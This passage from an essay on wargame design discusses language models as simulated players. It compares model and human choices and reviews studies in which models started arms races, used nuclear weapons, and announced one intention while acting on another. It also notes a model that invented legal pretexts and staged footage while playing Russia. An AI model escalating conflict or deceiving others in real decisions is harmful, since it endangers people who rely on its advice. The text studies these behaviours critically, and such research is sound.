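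This objection is strong against that tool but weaker against Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, which counted teams' choices and did not require anyone to invent a probability. Assigning whole teams at random also addresses most of the problem of mutual influence, because whatever happens inside a team becomes part of the result. Brightman and Dewey's college compared two groups in Final Destination 2, and the same design would have been much more convincing with twenty groups on each side.

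They are right about conversation, however, because two teams can make the same decision for opposite reasons. One may trust the weapon while the other expects the crew to override it, and a table of decisions would not show the difference. An open game is therefore better while nobody knows which beliefs matter. An experiment becomes worthwhile once the organiser can state one belief in a sentence and recruit dozens of groups, which is feasible for a short online game like SIGNAL but close to impossible with permanent secretaries. Even then, it is worth recording the teams' arguments, since this takes little effort compared with recruiting the teams.

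### Language models in the experts' seats

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, play the Taiwan Strait game. They simulated 80 games for each set-up. A single model wrote the whole discussion of a six-person team, using backgrounds like those of the real players, and then stated the team's choices. The table compares the results with those of the human teams.

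| Players | Actions, out of 21, chosen about as often as by humans | Chance of aggression in move two after aggression in move one | Chance of aggression in move two after de-escalation in move one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

"About as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, so the first column of figures probably overstates how closely the models matched the experts. The oldest model had the most matches, but it was also more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. All three were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon and, after the misfire, to increase weapons production at home. Longer simulated discussions produced more actions and fewer passive ones, so the advice depended partly on how much dialogue the researchers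 told the model to write.

The simulated players' discussions were poor. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, in what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. This is a serious weakness for elicitation, because people often state an assumption only when somebody challenges it. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's choices.

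That result casts doubt on the popular idea of using AI to simulate players who are hard to recruit. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* proposes generating Chinese and Russian players this way, citing studies in which synthetic answers mirrored those of various human groups. If a model plays pacifists and sociopaths similarly, someone who knows Chinese officials should check its portrayal of one.

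Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, found that personas mattered. In their software, Snow Globe, models played the leaders of two fictional countries that both claimed a province. "Doves" aimed to avoid war no matter what, and "hawks" had a national goal to pursue even if it meant starting one. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. These personas changed the players' objectives, whereas Lamparth and colleagues changed the players' characters but kept the president's priorities the same, which may explain why they saw no effect.

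All of these models are now old. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to produce better discussions, so we would need to test current models before concluding that they fail in the same way.

### Where the escalation comes from

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Jacquelyn Schneider and five co-authors, reported some form of escalation in all five models tested. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

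*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes simulated crises between two nuclear powers, in which models could announce one intention, act on another and remember being deceived. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games and that 76% included threats of strategic nuclear war. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme, often involving a first strike or annihilation, and that the models were not the companies' best.

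League and Dawson expected similar results from their own game about a border dispute, but their AI players went to nuclear war only after the designers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Giving that side new tactical nuclear weapons in an earlier version had not been enough. They suspect that game objectives cause much of the escalation that others attribute to the models or their training data. But their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways. The players in their first runs set their own goals, and the players in every run could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson had too few runs to tell which difference mattered.

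They propose an experiment to separate the effects of these two differences, using one scenario and one fixed version of one model. Half the players would be assigned a goal and half would choose their own. Within each half, some would write their moves freely and others would choose from a menu. A few hundred runs would be enough. If escalation followed the assigned goal under both kinds of move, the earlier studies' results would have reflected their rules at least as much as the models.

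A game from November 2025, reported in *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), led to the opposite complaint. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard. It never made a direct nuclear threat in five turns, and specialists on Russia found it more measured and logical than the Kremlin. Its instructions had included a penalty for escalation. The models and scenarios in these studies differ too much to compare directly, but both the restraint in Wolfe's game and the nuclear war in League and Dawson's are consistent with what the designers had asked for.

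### Why a thousand runs of one model are not a thousand experts

Suppose a model playing the prime minister's office orders a halt in 80% of a thousand runs, while 55% of real groups would do so. The usual margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points, but the estimate would be off by 25 points. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher with a thumb on the scale, who could weigh the same steak a hundred times and get a precise but inaccurate weight. Only a comparison with something outside the model can reveal the bias. Using models from several companies helps a little, but they have learned from much of the same text and may share mistakes.

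Running a model more times also adds no new experience. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie call the data from wargames "fundamentally, human data", because players bring institutional knowledge and unspoken professional beliefs that might never come up in an interview. A thousand runs of a model provide no more information than one about whether the tax office's access keys really expire every night. A model may not even respond to the state of the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before.

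Better models would not solve the problem, and could make it worse. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that people forget things, hold grudges and know far less than a language model does, and that these failings make a game more like a real conflict. Cohen's doubt that models will ever play as professionals do may prove wrong, but the point about knowledge matters a great deal for elicitation. The organiser wants to know whether officials have misread the statute, and a capable model might correctly read it as giving the regulator no power over ministries. A designer could tell the model to misread it, but that misreading would be the designer's own assumption about officials.

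A small panel best supports the claim that somebody in a responsible position holds a certain assumption. The same problem undermines that claim when the players are simulated, because even a thousand simulated officials who believe in an off switch would not show that any real official does.

League and Dawson make an exception for AI systems that will advise real decision-makers, because how those systems behave under pressure is itself worth studying. If the prime minister's office would consult an AI adviser in March 2028, the players representing that office should have one too, and the observers should note when they follow its advice. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes games in which intelligence officers work with AI assistants.

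### Rehearsing a game and playing the opponent

AI players are most clearly useful for testing a game before people play it. Hogan and Brennen used a single AI player to run HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents, in less than a minute, whereas a small group of people may need twenty minutes or more. The organiser of the halting game could run the first move 200 times overnight. If nearly every run ends with the regulator ordering a halt by ten o'clock, either the text or the model is biased towards that outcome. Changing one sentence, then trying another company's model, would help to show which. The runs might also reveal an ambiguous instruction, or a plan that the control team doesn't know how to rule on.

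Rehearsals with AI players can also help to plan an experiment with people. An organiser with 40 human groups can test only one or two changes to the scenario, but can first try fifty with AI players to help choose which to test with people. This will miss some important changes, because models may ignore a detail that matters to officials. If the AI players agree as readily as Lamparth's did, the rehearsal also won't show how long six real people need to reach a decision.

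During the game, a model can play an opponent when no suitable person is available. In Wolfe's game, the AI invented a legal justification for Russia's presence, and the attachés had to work out how to challenge it in public. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI responded with armed coast guard ships, a ban on Arctic oil exports, a protest at the United Nations and staged footage of the boarding. Some attachés wanted to keep up the pressure, while others feared losing the public argument. Their disagreement is evidence about NATO officers, even though the AI provoked it.

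The AI was less good at explaining its moves. It described what they achieved but not why it had preferred them, and it once proposed a UN environmental conference with no obvious purpose. Wolfe recommends giving an AI opponent a clear objective at the start and making it record the alternatives it rejects, much as the human groups in the halting game do on their decision sheets.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would go further and bar any wargame that uses language models from informing policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the use is safe. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions. One danger is that a model can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens, so an organiser who uses a model as a player should at least have somebody else make the rulings. Using models in rehearsals is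 less risky, as long as the results stay out of the findings. The organiser should store rehearsal logs separately from the record of the real game, because an entry such as "the regulator orders a halt" looks the same whether an official or a model wrote it.
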